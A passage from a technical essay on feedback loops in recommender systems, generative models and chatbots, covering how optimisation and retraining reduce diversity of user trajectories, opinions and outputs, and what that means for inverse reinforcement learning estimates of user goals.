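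A wrong objective and uninformative data often occur together, but they call for different remedies. If the volunteers' logs contain plenty of varied behaviour and the estimate still misses their goals, the model of how people choose is probably wrong, and collecting more data of any kind will not correct it. If the estimate improves once the system varies its behaviour at random, the model was adequate and the old log was not informative enough. Volunteers with set tasks may behave differently from ordinary users, so it also helps to ask a sample of ordinary users whether recent versions have served them better.

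In a simulation, the designer can rule out several causes by supplying the true reward. Li and colleagues' least constrained systems reached 4.21 when the logs were scored, instead of 2.45, so neither the measure nor the limits on change can explain the lower figure. A trap is also unlikely, unless the poor estimates themselves led the loop into one. The remaining possible causes are a wrong objective and uninformative data.

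## Why users' trajectories become more alike

Li and colleagues partly blame the weak result at connection factor 32 on trajectories that grow more alike from round to round, although they did not measure this. Such a loss can come from three places. If what happens next depends only on the current page and action, the entropy of a session with $n$ steps is

$$H(\zeta) = H(S_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} H(A_t \mid S_t) + \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} H(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t).$$

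The terms measure uncertainty about the starting page, the user's choice at each step and the system's answer at each step. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive a discounted version that weights step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the path continues at each step.

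Suppose every session begins on the same page and lasts 30 steps. The user has two equally likely actions at each step, and each action leads to one of eight equally likely pages. The table shows how the entropy, in bits, changes when the system becomes predictable and the user then develops a preference.

| | User's choice, per step | System's answer, per step | Whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
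| Original system | 1 | 3 | 120 |
| Each action always leads to the same page | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| The user also picks one action 90 per cent of the time | 0.47 | 0 | 14 |

An operator who only looked for repeated paths would miss most of this decline. In a log of 15,000 sessions, the size Li and colleagues used, probably no two sessions would be identical at an entropy of 120 bits or 30 bits. At 14 bits, about 640 sessions would follow the most common path. Counting whole paths in such a log cannot give an entropy above 13.9 bits, the value for 15,000 different paths. The operator therefore has to estimate the entropy at each step and add up the results.

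### How optimisation removes randomness

The system's answers lose their randomness because a designer gains nothing from it when the user policy is fixed. Let $W(s')$ be the value of sending the user to page $s'$, including everything that follows. A random answer to action $a$ on page $s$ is worth the average of these values, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it:

$$\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, W(s') \;\le\; \max_{s'} W(s').$$

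Always sending the user to the best permitted page is therefore at least as good as any random rule. This holds for every page and action, so some deterministic transition rule is always optimal. A random rule can match it only if it chooses among permitted pages tied for the highest value.

The user's choices can also become more predictable, because the user can now tell which action is better. Li and colleagues' simulated users choose by soft value iteration. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. Suppose one link leads at random to one of eight pages, one worth 2.2 and the others worth nothing, and a second link leads only to worthless pages. The first link is worth 0.27 on average, and the user picks it 57 per cent of the time. Once the system always responds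 to that link with the good page, the link's value rises to 2.2 and the user picks it 90 per cent of the time.

However, optimisation can also make the user's choices less predictable. If the design allows both links to open the good page, the best transition rule makes them both do so. The links are then equally good, so the user picks each half the time. The log still contains one bit per step, but all of it is in the clicks because the sequence of pages is always the same. Li and colleagues' remark concerns the states that trajectories pass through, so it could be true even if their users' actions stayed varied.

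### Why loose constraints could make it worse

The value $W(s')$ depends only on where the user arrives. If any page can follow any action, the best next page is therefore the same everywhere, and the optimised system can send every user there at every step. Li and colleagues similarly explain that their problem needs constraints because the system could otherwise always deliver the most valuable state in one step.

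The effect is weaker under weaker constraints. With 64 pages and a connection factor of 32, a given action can lead to the highest-valued page half the time. When it can't, it can lead to the second-best page about half the time. If the connections are random and no two pages tie, the best page is the successor for about 50 per cent of all combinations of page and action, the second-best for 25 per cent, the third-best for 13 per cent, and so on. The entropy of these shares is about 2 bits, the same as for four equally common pages. The equivalent number of equally common pages is about 18 at factor 8 and 52 at factor 2. With only two possible successors per action, most actions cannot lead to the highest-valued page, so routes stay different.

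This calculation is only a rough guide to the real logs, because it counts every combination equally, whereas users visit some pages more than others. It also depends on there being no ties in reward. In the simulation, a quarter of the states have the same true reward, so a system using the true reward could spread users over many of them with almost no loss of reward. Estimated rewards are hardly ever exactly equal, so the optimiser will pick whichever state has the highest estimate, even if it is ahead only by chance, and send as many users there as the connections allow.

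This account is plausible, but nobody has tested it on Li and colleagues' simulation. If it is right, paths should have converged most in the 2018 version, where any state could follow any action. That version still came close to the best possible value, so a loss of diversity may not have held the value down at factor 32.

### Repeated selection

Diversity can also fall because a system learns from its own selected output. Image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures for each request, and the pictures people choose can end up in the training data of later models. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, model this as a loop. In each round, the model produces $K$ candidates, a person picks one with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is the reward of candidate $x$,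 and the next model learns only from the picks. When $K$ is very large, the new distribution is

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}.$$

Each round multiplies the probabilities by the same exponential, so $t$ rounds weight the original probabilities by $e^{t\,r(x)}$. A small constant preference applied for $t$ rounds therefore has the same effect as a single round with a preference $t$ times as strong.

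Suppose a generator starts with 60 per cent photographs and 40 per cent drawings, and people's reward is 0.41 higher for a photograph, which multiplies the odds of a photograph by 1.5 each round. After five rounds, 92 per cent of the output is photographs and the entropy has fallen from 0.97 to 0.40 bits. After 11 rounds, drawings make up less than 1 per cent, although people's taste has not changed. With only two candidates per choice, drawings take 20 rounds to fall below 1 per cent, because many pairs contain two pictures of the same kind, so people cannot choose between a photograph and a drawing.

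Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop converges to the best outcomes the first model could produce, in their original proportions. The theorem has four main conditions:

- The reward stays fixed and has an upper limit $r_*$ among the first model's outputs.
- The first model produces outcomes with exactly this highest reward with a probability above zero.
- Each new model learns only from selected output.
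- Each new model reproduces the distribution of the selected output perfectly.

Without the second condition, a weaker result still holds. The average of $e^r$ approaches its maximum, and the variance of $e^r$ goes to zero. In each round, the average rises by at least $\frac{K-1}{K}\,\mathrm{Var}(e^r)/e^{r_*}$. The loop therefore improves fastest while outcomes differ in reward, and each improvement reduces that difference.

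The theorem allows diversity to rise in some rounds before it falls. If drawings were the favourite and started at 10 per cent, selection would first bring the two kinds closer to equal shares, raising the entropy, and drawings would then take over. An operator could therefore see diversity rise for several rounds in a loop that ends with almost none.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, an image model produced 50,000 pictures, and an image classifier was used in place of people to select 2,500 of them. When the reward was the classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) also found that the share of aeroplanes grew when they were the preferred class.

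These experiments confirm that the mechanism works with imperfect models and limited samples, but they studied generated pictures rather than users' trajectories. A trajectory depends on both the user and the system, and users can respond to a narrower system by searching differently or leaving. The theorem applies most directly to systems that learn by imitating their own successful sessions, such as a chatbot trained on the replies people chose.

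#### When taste follows the output

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) add users whose taste drifts towards what the model shows them. They describe each output $x$ by a vector of features, $\varphi(x)$, and taste by a vector of weights, $w$. The reward is high when the two vectors point in the same direction. After each round, taste moves a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards the average features of the new outputs.

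With a fixed reward, the model converges to the best outcomes wherever the loop starts, as long as the initial model can produce them. Wei and colleagues prove that when taste drifts, the model can settle on any single outcome, with users' taste fully adjusted to it. If that outcome's features differ from those of all others, and both the model's output and users' taste start close enough to it, the share of all other outcomes shrinks geometrically to zero, and faster with a larger $K$. The final result can therefore reflect an early advantage rather than what users originally wanted most.

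Their CIFAR-10 experiment only partly illustrates this. When users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10 to over 95 per cent in 20 rounds, and when they preferred cats, cats came to dominate. But users' tastes moved only 1 per cent of the way towards the class they already favoured in each round, and at most 18 per cent over the whole run. Users with fixed preferences would have produced almost the same result. A better test would start with users who like several classes nearly equally and check whether a class that gets ahead by chance comes to dominate.

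### What slows the loss

Randomness in people's choices slows selection but doesn't stop it. If half of all picks in the example with photographs and drawings were random, photographs would reach 80 per cent instead of 92 after five rounds, and would still eventually displace drawings.

Exact ties in reward stop this convergence, because outcomes with the same reward keep their relative shares. In practice, ties break easily. Ferbach and colleagues also ran their loop with a reward that didn't target any class, which was how confident the classifier was about a picture, whatever it showed. The shares of the ten classes still diverged, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. With a limited number of samples, even the shares of exactly tied outcomes would change by chance.

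A user who gets an entropy bonus, as in the model that Gleave and Toyer describe, never gives up any action completely. The designer's side can have a similar term. If the designer pays a penalty of $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an old transition rule $T_0$ at each step, the best new rule is

$$T(s' \mid s,a) \;\propto\; T_0(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{W(s')/\lambda},$$

where $W$ now also counts future penalties. The best page becomes more likely but never certain, unless the old rule had already excluded the others. The formula also shows why it matters which system the penalty refers to. If $T_0$ is always the first system, the exponent reflects a single round of optimisation. If $T_0$ is the previous round's system, the exponents add up over the rounds, as they do in repeated selection, and the randomness still disappears.

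When users have different goals, a random rule can do better than a deterministic one that depends only on the current page and action. Suppose a site opens either an article or a page of pictures, 60 per cent of visitors want the article, and anyone who gets the wrong page searches again. If the site always opens the article, the other 40 per cent never see the pictures, and the average reward is 0.54 with $\gamma = 0.9$. If it chooses at random each time, everyone eventually gets what they want, and the average is 0.82. This is consistent with the earlier argument, which assumed that a user's next action depends only on the current page, because here it also depends on what the user came for. A site that remembers what it has already shown could open the article first and the pictures second, which raises the average to 0.864. That rule is deterministic, but different users would still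 take different paths.

New users play a role similar to that of outside data for a generator, because the system has not shaped their habits. If half of each round's training data in the example came from the original 60–40 mixture, the output would settle at 68 per cent photographs. Ferbach and colleagues saw a similar effect when real images made up two thirds of the training data. The ten classes kept roughly equal shares, and the reward still rose before levelling off. They prove that selection cannot move the output far from the real data if the ratio of selected to real data is below $1/(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of candidates people choose among. When $K$ is large, meeting this condition takes far more real data than selected data.

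Wei and colleagues found that the effect was weaker with more real data. Four classes that users did not initially prefer began with shares of about 10 per cent each. After 20 rounds, their shares were between 5.9 and 7.7 per cent when half the training data were real, and between 9.7 and 11.3 per cent when four fifths were. They also prove that, with enough real data, the loop has a single end point, whatever the initial output and taste. For the sharpness of choice in their experiments, the proof requires selected data to make up less than about one ten-billionth of the training data. But the runs with 10 per cent selected data stayed close to uniform, so a loop can tolerate far more selected data than the theorem allows.

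New users make the choices in the log more varied, but they cannot restore randomness in the system's answers or visit pages that the optimised system no longer offers.

### Measuring diversity

Path entropy measures how unpredictable a whole trajectory is. *The Entropy of Conditional Markov Trajectories* (Kafsi, Grossglauser and Thiran, 2012) studies it for a traveller with a known start and destination. They show that it equals the uncertainty about the next step at each place, multiplied by the expected number of visits there and summed over all places, so it can be computed even when loops allow infinitely many routes. They also calculate the entropy that remains once an intermediate stop is known. In one example, the entropy is 1.56 bits but falls to zero if the traveller is known to have passed through a particular place, because only one route goes through it.

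The effective number of states is $2^{H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the distribution of visits across states. It equals the actual number of states if all of them get equally many visits. Pairwise overlap is the number of states that appear in both of two sessions divided by the number that appear in either, averaged over all pairs of sessions.

These measures can disagree, as the panda site shows:

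| Panda site | Path entropy (bits) | Effective number of pages | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 3.75 | 0.76 |
| After the redesign, before anyone adapts | 0.97 | 2.80 | 0.84 |
| Picture-seekers have learned to type "panda pictures" | 0.97 | 2.80 | 0.68 |
| Picture-seekers settle for the photograph in the article | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The redesign removes the mixed page from people's routes, so the effective number of pages falls. Path entropy stays the same because there are still two kinds of session, and it doesn't measure how much they have in common. Overlap rises at first because picture-seekers have to pass through the article, then falls below its original level when they no longer do.

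All three measures can mix up differences between people with variety in one person's behaviour. If $U$ is the identity of the user, path entropy splits into

$$H(\zeta) = \underbrace{H(\zeta \mid U)}_{\text{within users}} + \underbrace{H(\zeta) - H(\zeta \mid U)}_{\text{between users}}.$$

Suppose half the users of a predictable site click the left link 30 times in a row, and the other half always click the right one. The pooled log shows a 50–50 split at every step, so adding up the entropy of each step gives 30 bits. But users follow only two paths, so the true entropy is 1 bit, all of it from differences between users. If every user instead tossed a coin at each step, the true entropy would be 30 bits, all of it from variation within users. To tell the two cases apart, an operator has to link the clicks within each session. To separate stable habits from chance, the operator also has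 to link several sessions from the same person. Li and colleagues' simulated optimal users all share one policy, so their logs contain no diversity between users for the loop to reduce.

More similar paths can also mean that a task has become easy. Someone who tries four different searches before finding a page leaves a more varied record than someone who finds it at once. On the panda site, the average reward rose from 0.81 to 0.9 while the effective number of pages fell from 3.75 to 2.80. Such an improvement mainly reduces diversity within users, because each person has less need to try different routes to the same goal. Diversity between users should remain as long as people still want different things. In the last two rows of the table, every session is two pages long. Diversity is 0.97 bits, all of it between users, when picture-seekers have learned the new query, but zero when they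 settle for the article.

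## Loss of diversity measured in recommender systems and chatbots

People can behave more alike simply because a task has become easier, so a study of narrowing needs a baseline: how alike people would be if everyone got what suited them best. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) provides one by simulating ordinary recommender systems alongside an ideal one that ranks items by each user's true preferences. The 100 simulated users have different tastes, which never change.

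### Simulated recommenders

At each step of the simulation, ten new items arrive and every user picks one. Users know on average 98 per cent of an item's value to them in advance, but they favour items near the top of the list. An item in tenth place has to look 6.3 times as valuable as the item in first place to be chosen over it. The recommender therefore strongly influences choices even though users know their own tastes well.

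Chaney and colleagues tested five systems, which ranked items by popularity, by their attributes, by the choices of a user's friends, by patterns in everyone's past choices (matrix factorisation) or at random. In some runs they trained the system once, after 50 steps, and in others they retrained it at every step after the first ten. To measure similarity, they paired each user with the most similar user according to the system, calculated the overlap between the two users' choices, and subtracted the same pair's overlap under the ideal system.

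When the system trained only once, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated training, overlap rose above the ideal level under every system except the random one, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in value to users. Randomly paired users also became too similar, most of all under the popularity system and least under the attribute-based one. People often choose an item because it is at the top of the list, but the system treats the choice as evidence of taste and moves the item up for similar users.

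Users who got less value than they would have under the ideal system tended to be those whose behaviour had become most similar to their neighbour's. Chaney and colleagues suggest that the system's simplified model of taste fits these users poorly. They present the excess overlap as curves, which show its direction more reliably than its size. The comparison between the two training schedules is also imperfect, because the repeatedly trained systems started with 10 steps of data instead of 50.

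In this simulation, behaviour narrows although nobody's taste changes. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied the opposite case, in which each recommendation can change how interested a user is in an item. If $\mu_t$ lists the user's interest in every item at step $t$, they call the process weakly degenerate when

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} \lVert \mu_t - \mu_0 \rVert = \infty,$$

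which means that interest moves further from its starting point than any fixed limit, though it may come back. In strong degeneracy, the distance itself goes to infinity, so interest never returns.

Weak degeneracy requires only that, above some level of interest, each showing of an item has some chance of raising interest further, and below that level some chance of lowering it. Even a user whose interest usually drifts back to normal meets this condition, because a long enough run of chance events will eventually carry that interest past any limit. Strong degeneracy also requires that each change in interest is limited in size, and that on average very high interest rises further and very low interest falls further. It is the more worrying of the two, and whether real users meet its conditions is an empirical question.

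Jiang and colleagues simulated a user who sees five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Every recommender except one that chose at random soon narrowed its selection to about five items, and the user's strongest interests narrowed too. A recommender given the user's exact current interests changed them faster than two that had to estimate them from clicks. Adding a little noise to this recommender sped up the change further, because it then found items whose appeal grew more quickly, but a lot of noise slowed the change. A growing catalogue stopped the drift in interests only for recommenders that tried out the new items.

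The simulation has only one user, so it can't show whether people become more alike. Two people with different initial interests might end up with different sets of five items. Each person's choices would then be less varied, but the two people would differ more from each other.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, based their simulation on purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and listening histories from 366 users of the music site Last.fm. Simulated users accept a recommendation with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise choose for themselves. The recommender retrains at regular intervals.

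When Barlacchi and colleagues held the adoption rate fixed and followed users over time, individual diversity fell with every recommender and on both datasets. At the end of the simulation, however, users with a higher adoption rate had more varied consumption than users with a lower one. An operator who compared heavy and light users of recommendations on a single day would therefore miss the decline, and might conclude that recommendations broaden people's choices. Demand across the whole population often became more concentrated on popular items, though this varied with the recommender and the dataset.

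The recommender may not have caused all of the decline in diversity over time. When simulated users choose for themselves, 40 per cent of the items they consider are bestsellers and another 40 per cent are items they have often chosen before. These habits would tend to persist without any recommendations. Barlacchi and colleagues also report that the adoption rate mainly affects the level of diversity and has little effect on how it changes over the long run. If recommendations were the main cause, one would expect diversity to fall faster among users who follow them more often.

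### Recommenders in use

The largest recent field experiment found that better recommendations made viewing slightly less concentrated. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 60-day test on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers in early 2025. One group kept the pre-test recommender, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during the test. None of these improvements targeted titles by popularity. All the researchers worked at Netflix.

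They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, $\sum_j s_j^2$, where $s_j$ is title $j$'s share of all plays. This is the probability that two plays picked at random are of the same title. The improvements lowered the index by 5.7 per cent for recommendations and 1.2 per cent for plays. Most of the shift was from the top 5 per cent of titles to moderately popular ones, and the share of the less popular half of the catalogue hardly changed.

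People also watched slightly more, with viewing hours rising by 0.37 per cent and plays by 0.62 per cent. The number of different titles per person rose by 1.2 per cent, so individual viewing broadened too. Viewers finished more titles, but the share of titles they watched for at least 30 minutes fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues suggest this happened because the new recommender led people to try some titles they would otherwise have skipped.

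Like path entropy, the index combines differences between viewers with variety in each viewer's choices, so it cannot show whether viewers became more alike or less alike.

The experiment also tests improvements to the recommender, not the effect of retraining itself. Netflix had been learning from its members' choices for years before the test, so any earlier narrowing was present in both groups. The result is good evidence that a better recommender doesn't have to concentrate viewing further, but it can't show how diverse viewing would be without the feedback loop.

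Aridor and colleagues explain the shift by noting that recommenders tend to fall back on popular titles when they have little information about a person's taste, and that better inference reduces this tendency. Their explanation agrees with Chaney and colleagues' simulation, where users were more alike than they would have been under a perfectly informed system. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, however, a perfectly informed recommender narrowed the user's interests quickly, because interests there follow exposure. Greater accuracy should therefore preserve diversity if tastes are stable, but may reduce it if people come to like whatever they see. Two months is a short time to detect a slow change in taste.

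Earlier field evidence is mixed, partly because researchers mean different things by diversity. Aridor and colleagues cite a 2020 Spotify experiment by Holtz and colleagues as evidence that personalised recommendations can spread listening over more items. Barlacchi and colleagues cite it as evidence that recommendations reduce the diversity of listening over time. Both could be right, since each listener may settle into a narrower niche that differs from other listeners' niches.

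According to Jiang and colleagues, a 2014 analysis of the film site MovieLens found that both the recommended films and the films people engaged with became less diverse over time. The trend alone doesn't show how much of this the recommender caused, because people also naturally tend to settle on what they like.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) comes closer to testing a complete loop outside a simulation. It reports a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The campaign changed users' behaviour, the recommender learned from the change, and after the campaign ended the feed still favoured different categories and engagement remained higher. This is evidence that a real recommender can make a brief change in behaviour last, but it does not settle whether such changes make users' choices more alike.

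### When a chatbot repeats its users' beliefs

A recommender can give each person a different list, whereas a chatbot's operator usually trains one model on feedback from all users. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that such training can cause lock-in, in which a whole population settles permanently on a false belief.

Their mathematical model has one chatbot and $N-1$ people, all estimating the same unknown number. At every step, each person makes a new measurement with random error and combines it with the chatbot's latest estimate. The chatbot forms that estimate from the people's beliefs. The weight $\lambda_1$ sets how much the chatbot relies on each person's stated confidence, and $\lambda_2$ sets how much each person relies on the chatbot's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief and one's own as equally reliable.

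People make one mistake in the model. They treat the chatbot as an independent source, although its estimate already contains their own earlier beliefs. Suppose the chatbot becomes more confident by one unit. Each person adds $\lambda_2$ units to their own confidence, and the chatbot then takes back $\lambda_1\lambda_2$ units from each of $N-1$ people. The threshold is therefore

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 = 1.$$

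Above the threshold, the group gets back more confidence than it puts out, so its confidence grows exponentially even without new evidence. Real evidence grows only linearly with time and soon has almost no influence, so the group's estimate stays close to wherever the early measurements happened to put it. At or below the threshold, new measurements keep enough weight to bring everyone towards the true value. In numerical runs, the group approached the true value when the product was 0.9 and settled on a wrong value every time when it was 1.1.

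If the chatbot adds up everyone's confidence, then with 100 people the product exceeds 1 as soon as both weights are above 0.1, which seems easy to satisfy. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual tends to fall as a group grows. If the chatbot averages people's beliefs instead, with $\lambda_1 = 1/(N-1)$, the threshold becomes $\lambda_2 = 1$ whatever the size of the group, so lock-in requires people to trust the chatbot more than themselves.

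The theorem also doesn't establish how wrong the final belief will be, and it could be only slightly off. People come to agree on both sides of the threshold, and below it they agree on the truth. Qiu and colleagues use falling diversity as an early sign of lock-in, but in their own model it is equally a sign that people are learning the right answer.

The second simulation uses opinions instead of numbers. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, plays 100 people who hold views on four topics from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model plays an authority that reads all 100 opinions and sends out a summary. The simulated people then revise their views according to how much they are told to trust the authority. A larger model, GPT-4.1, places each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

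On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale, at around 0.1 or 0.9. On the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the group started with two opposing camps and an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly everyone was close to 0.9. Qiu and colleagues found that opinions converged on extreme views across eight runs.

The authority learns by reading the current opinions, so no model is retrained in this simulation. The simulated people also receive no new facts from outside. Since one model plays everyone, its biases could pull all the participants in the same direction. The simulation can show how convergence might happen, but real people read other sources and often disagree with a chatbot.

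### What people wrote to ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real use by analysing WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people held through a website giving access to OpenAI's models. The collection covers about a year, with a four-month gap in the GPT-4 data. They first removed 97,809 conversations whose repeated openings suggested automated use. They then used a language model to extract the concepts mentioned or implied in each conversation, and arranged these concepts in a tree of ever broader clusters. Their main analysis uses only the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

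Their main measure, lineage diversity, starts with two concepts $u$ and $v$ picked at random from people's messages. If the whole tree has $|\mathcal{T}|$ concepts and the smallest cluster containing both has $|\mathcal{T}_{uv}|$, then

$$D = 1 - \frac{\log \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\mathcal{T}|/|\mathcal{T}_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log |\mathcal{T}|}.$$

The result is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, it is 0.5 if every pair belongs to a cluster of 1,000.

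This measure is very sensitive to exact repetition. If 0.1 per cent of pairs are identical and the rest are unrelated, its value is 0.5. If the share of identical pairs rises to 1 per cent, the value drops to 0.33. A small group of users who keep returning to one subject could therefore lower the value sharply, even if no one else changed their behaviour.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether diversity declined over time, and whether the trend turned downwards when the website switched to a new version of a model. In the first test, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell significantly in messages to GPT-4 but rose significantly in messages to the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the analysis included all concepts, diversity in the GPT-3.5 Turbo messages fell. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved different tasks to different models, but think this does not fully explain the difference.

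For the second test, they fitted separate curves to the data before and after each switch and compared the slopes at the switching date. Most other influences, such as a gradual change in who uses the website, should not bend the trend on exactly that day. By the main measure, the trend turned down significantly at all three switches they could study. Other measures gave fairly consistent results for two of the switches. For the third, to the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, several measures showed no significant change, and the estimated change in the trend for topic entropy was upward (p = 0.06).

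A new version could still produce such a bend by attracting or driving away particular groups of users. Qiu and colleagues therefore also followed individuals among the most active 1 per cent, controlling for time, language, conversation length and other differences. The table shows the estimated change in diversity for each additional version update. The last column compares this change with the residual standard deviation, calculated from their published regression results.

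| Measure, value-laden concepts | Change per update | p | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage diversity (main measure, unscaled) | −106 | 0.070 | −0.12 |
| Topic entropy | −0.106 | 0.035 | −0.14 |
| Difference in topics between conversations | −0.101 | 0.030 | −0.14 |
| Depth diversity, an alternative based on the tree | −0.001 | 0.983 | 0.00 |

The estimates are all negative but small, and the main measure narrowly misses the usual significance threshold. Two further versions of lineage diversity, which include concepts unrelated to values, also gave negative estimates, but these could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50 and 0.35). Of the six estimates, two are significant, both from measures that Qiu and colleagues treat as secondary.

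Even if updates definitely reduced diversity, that would not show that the cause was a feedback loop through users' data. A new version may, for example, word its answers differently or refuse different requests. People may then ask fewer or different follow-up questions, whether or not the model has learned anything from earlier users. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why diversity falls after updates.

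Among less active users in their data, however, people who had more conversations used a wider range of concepts, while among the most active users the range narrowed with use. The widening may occur because new users discover more things to do with a chatbot. Those who find it unhelpful may also leave early, which would make the remaining users look more varied.

### Simulation, observation and experiment

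Other research on language models mostly measures influence in one direction. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a finding that words ChatGPT favours became abruptly more common in spontaneous speech within two years of its release. It also cites evidence that alignment, the training that fits a model to human preferences, reduces the variety of concepts in the model's output. Qiu and colleagues cite studies of writing and creative work in which language models made a group's output less diverse, and experiments in which AI amplified people's biases. These effects could be parts of a loop, but showing this would require evidence that a model trained on data from the influenced people became less diverse and then reduced people's diversity further.

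The table separates the kinds of evidence by whether the system learns from people it has already influenced.

| Type of evidence | Does the system learn from people it has influenced? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: Chaney and colleagues | Yes, at every step | Users become more alike than under an ideal system |
| Simulation: Jiang and colleagues | Yes, for the recommenders that learn from clicks | One user's interests narrow |
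| Simulation: Barlacchi and colleagues | Yes, at regular intervals | Each user's choices become less varied over time |
| Simulation: Qiu and colleagues, 100 agents | It reads their latest opinions but does not retrain | Opinions converge |
| Observation: Qiu and colleagues, WildChat | Probably, but the data do not establish it | Trends turn down after updates, with mixed results over time |
| Experiment: Aridor and colleagues | The experiment does not vary this | Viewing becomes slightly less concentrated |
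| Experiment: *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* | Yes | A temporary change in behaviour has lasting effects on the feed |

An operator could test the whole loop by varying the source of the training data. One group of users would get a system that retrains on their own records, and a second group would get one that retrains on the same number of records from people who have never used it. Both systems would start identical and update on the same days. If the first group's behaviour became less diverse than the second's over several rounds, the loop would be the likely cause. Qiu and colleagues point out that companies with their own chatbots are best placed to run randomised trials. Outside researchers could use a browser extension to alter a chatbot's answers at random, which would test the chatbot's influence on people but not the effect of retraining.

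## What similar trajectories do to inference about the user's objective

When every user in a log takes the same path, the log can be strong evidence of what they want or no evidence at all, depending on whether they could have taken a different one. This follows from the mathematics of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which the Interactive System Optimizer (ISO) uses to estimate rewards.

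### How a log determines the weights

Suppose for now that each action on a page always leads to the same next page. Let $\phi(\zeta)$ be the feature counts of a session, the sum of $\phi(S_t)$ over its pages. If every page has its own feature, these are simply the numbers of visits. With $\bar\phi$ as the average over the logged sessions, the average log-likelihood of the weights is

$$\ell(\theta) = \theta^\top \bar\phi - \log Z(\theta).$$

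The first term rises when the weights favour pages that people visited. The second subtracts the appeal of all possible paths. The slope and curvature of this function are

$$\nabla \ell(\theta) = \bar\phi - \mathbb{E}_\theta[\phi(\zeta)], \qquad \nabla^2 \ell(\theta) = -\mathrm{Cov}_\theta[\phi(\zeta)].$$

The slope is the observed feature counts minus the model's expected counts, and the two sets of counts are equal at the best weights. The curvature measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from the best ones. If feature counts vary a lot between sessions, the fit worsens quickly and the weights can be estimated precisely from the log. If a feature has the same count on every possible path, its variance is zero and any value of its weight fits equally well.

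For a single feature in a log of $N$ sessions, the standard error of the weight (the typical size of its random error) is about $1/\sqrt{N\,\mathrm{Var}(\phi)}$. If a share $p$ of sessions contains the feature once and the rest lack it, $\mathrm{Var}(\phi)$ is $p(1-p)$. The table uses these formulas with $N = 15{,}000$, the size of Li and colleagues' logs.

| Share of sessions with the feature | Sessions without it | Standard error of the weight | Sessions needed to match the first row |
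|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7,500 | 0.016 | 15,000 |
| 98% | 300 | 0.058 | about 191,000 |
| 99.99% | 1.5 on average | 0.82 | about 37.5 million |

The formula is only a rough guide in the last row, because about 22 per cent of such logs would have the feature in every session. For those logs, the likelihood would keep rising with the weight and have no maximum.

With several features, a log can determine only some combinations of their weights. On the original panda site, for example, 15,000 sessions determine the difference between the article and picture weights (0.41, with a standard error of 0.017), but not either weight individually. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the squared error of the weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of sessions, even if users don't visit every page. But they weight the error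 by the curvature, so an error in a direction without curvature counts as zero, however large it is.

### Similarity that users chose and similarity that the system imposed

Suppose all 15,000 sessions end on the article. On one site, people saw links to both the article and the pictures, and everyone clicked the article. On another, the query opened the article and people could not reach the pictures. The two logs contain the same final pages.

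The first log is strong evidence that people prefer the article to the pictures. If the article's weight were less than 8.5 above the pictures' weight, a log this size would have less than a 5 per cent chance of containing no clicks on the pictures. The log sets no upper limit on the difference, so it can't give a precise estimate. On the second site, only one path is possible, and its probability is 1 whatever the weights are, so the log is no evidence of preference. A site where people overlook the link to the pictures is closer to the second case, but the model would treat it as the first.

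The distinction is harder to preserve when the system's answers are random. Suppose a page has a single "next" button, which opens the article after 90 per cent of clicks and the pictures after 10 per cent. Users can't choose which one opens, so the log can't show which they prefer. The table shows what three versions of the method would still infer from 15,000 sessions.

| Version of the method | Article's weight minus pictures' weight | Standard error |
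|---|---|---|
| No transition probabilities | 2.20 | 0.027 |
| Transition probabilities multiply each path's probability | 0 | 0.027 |
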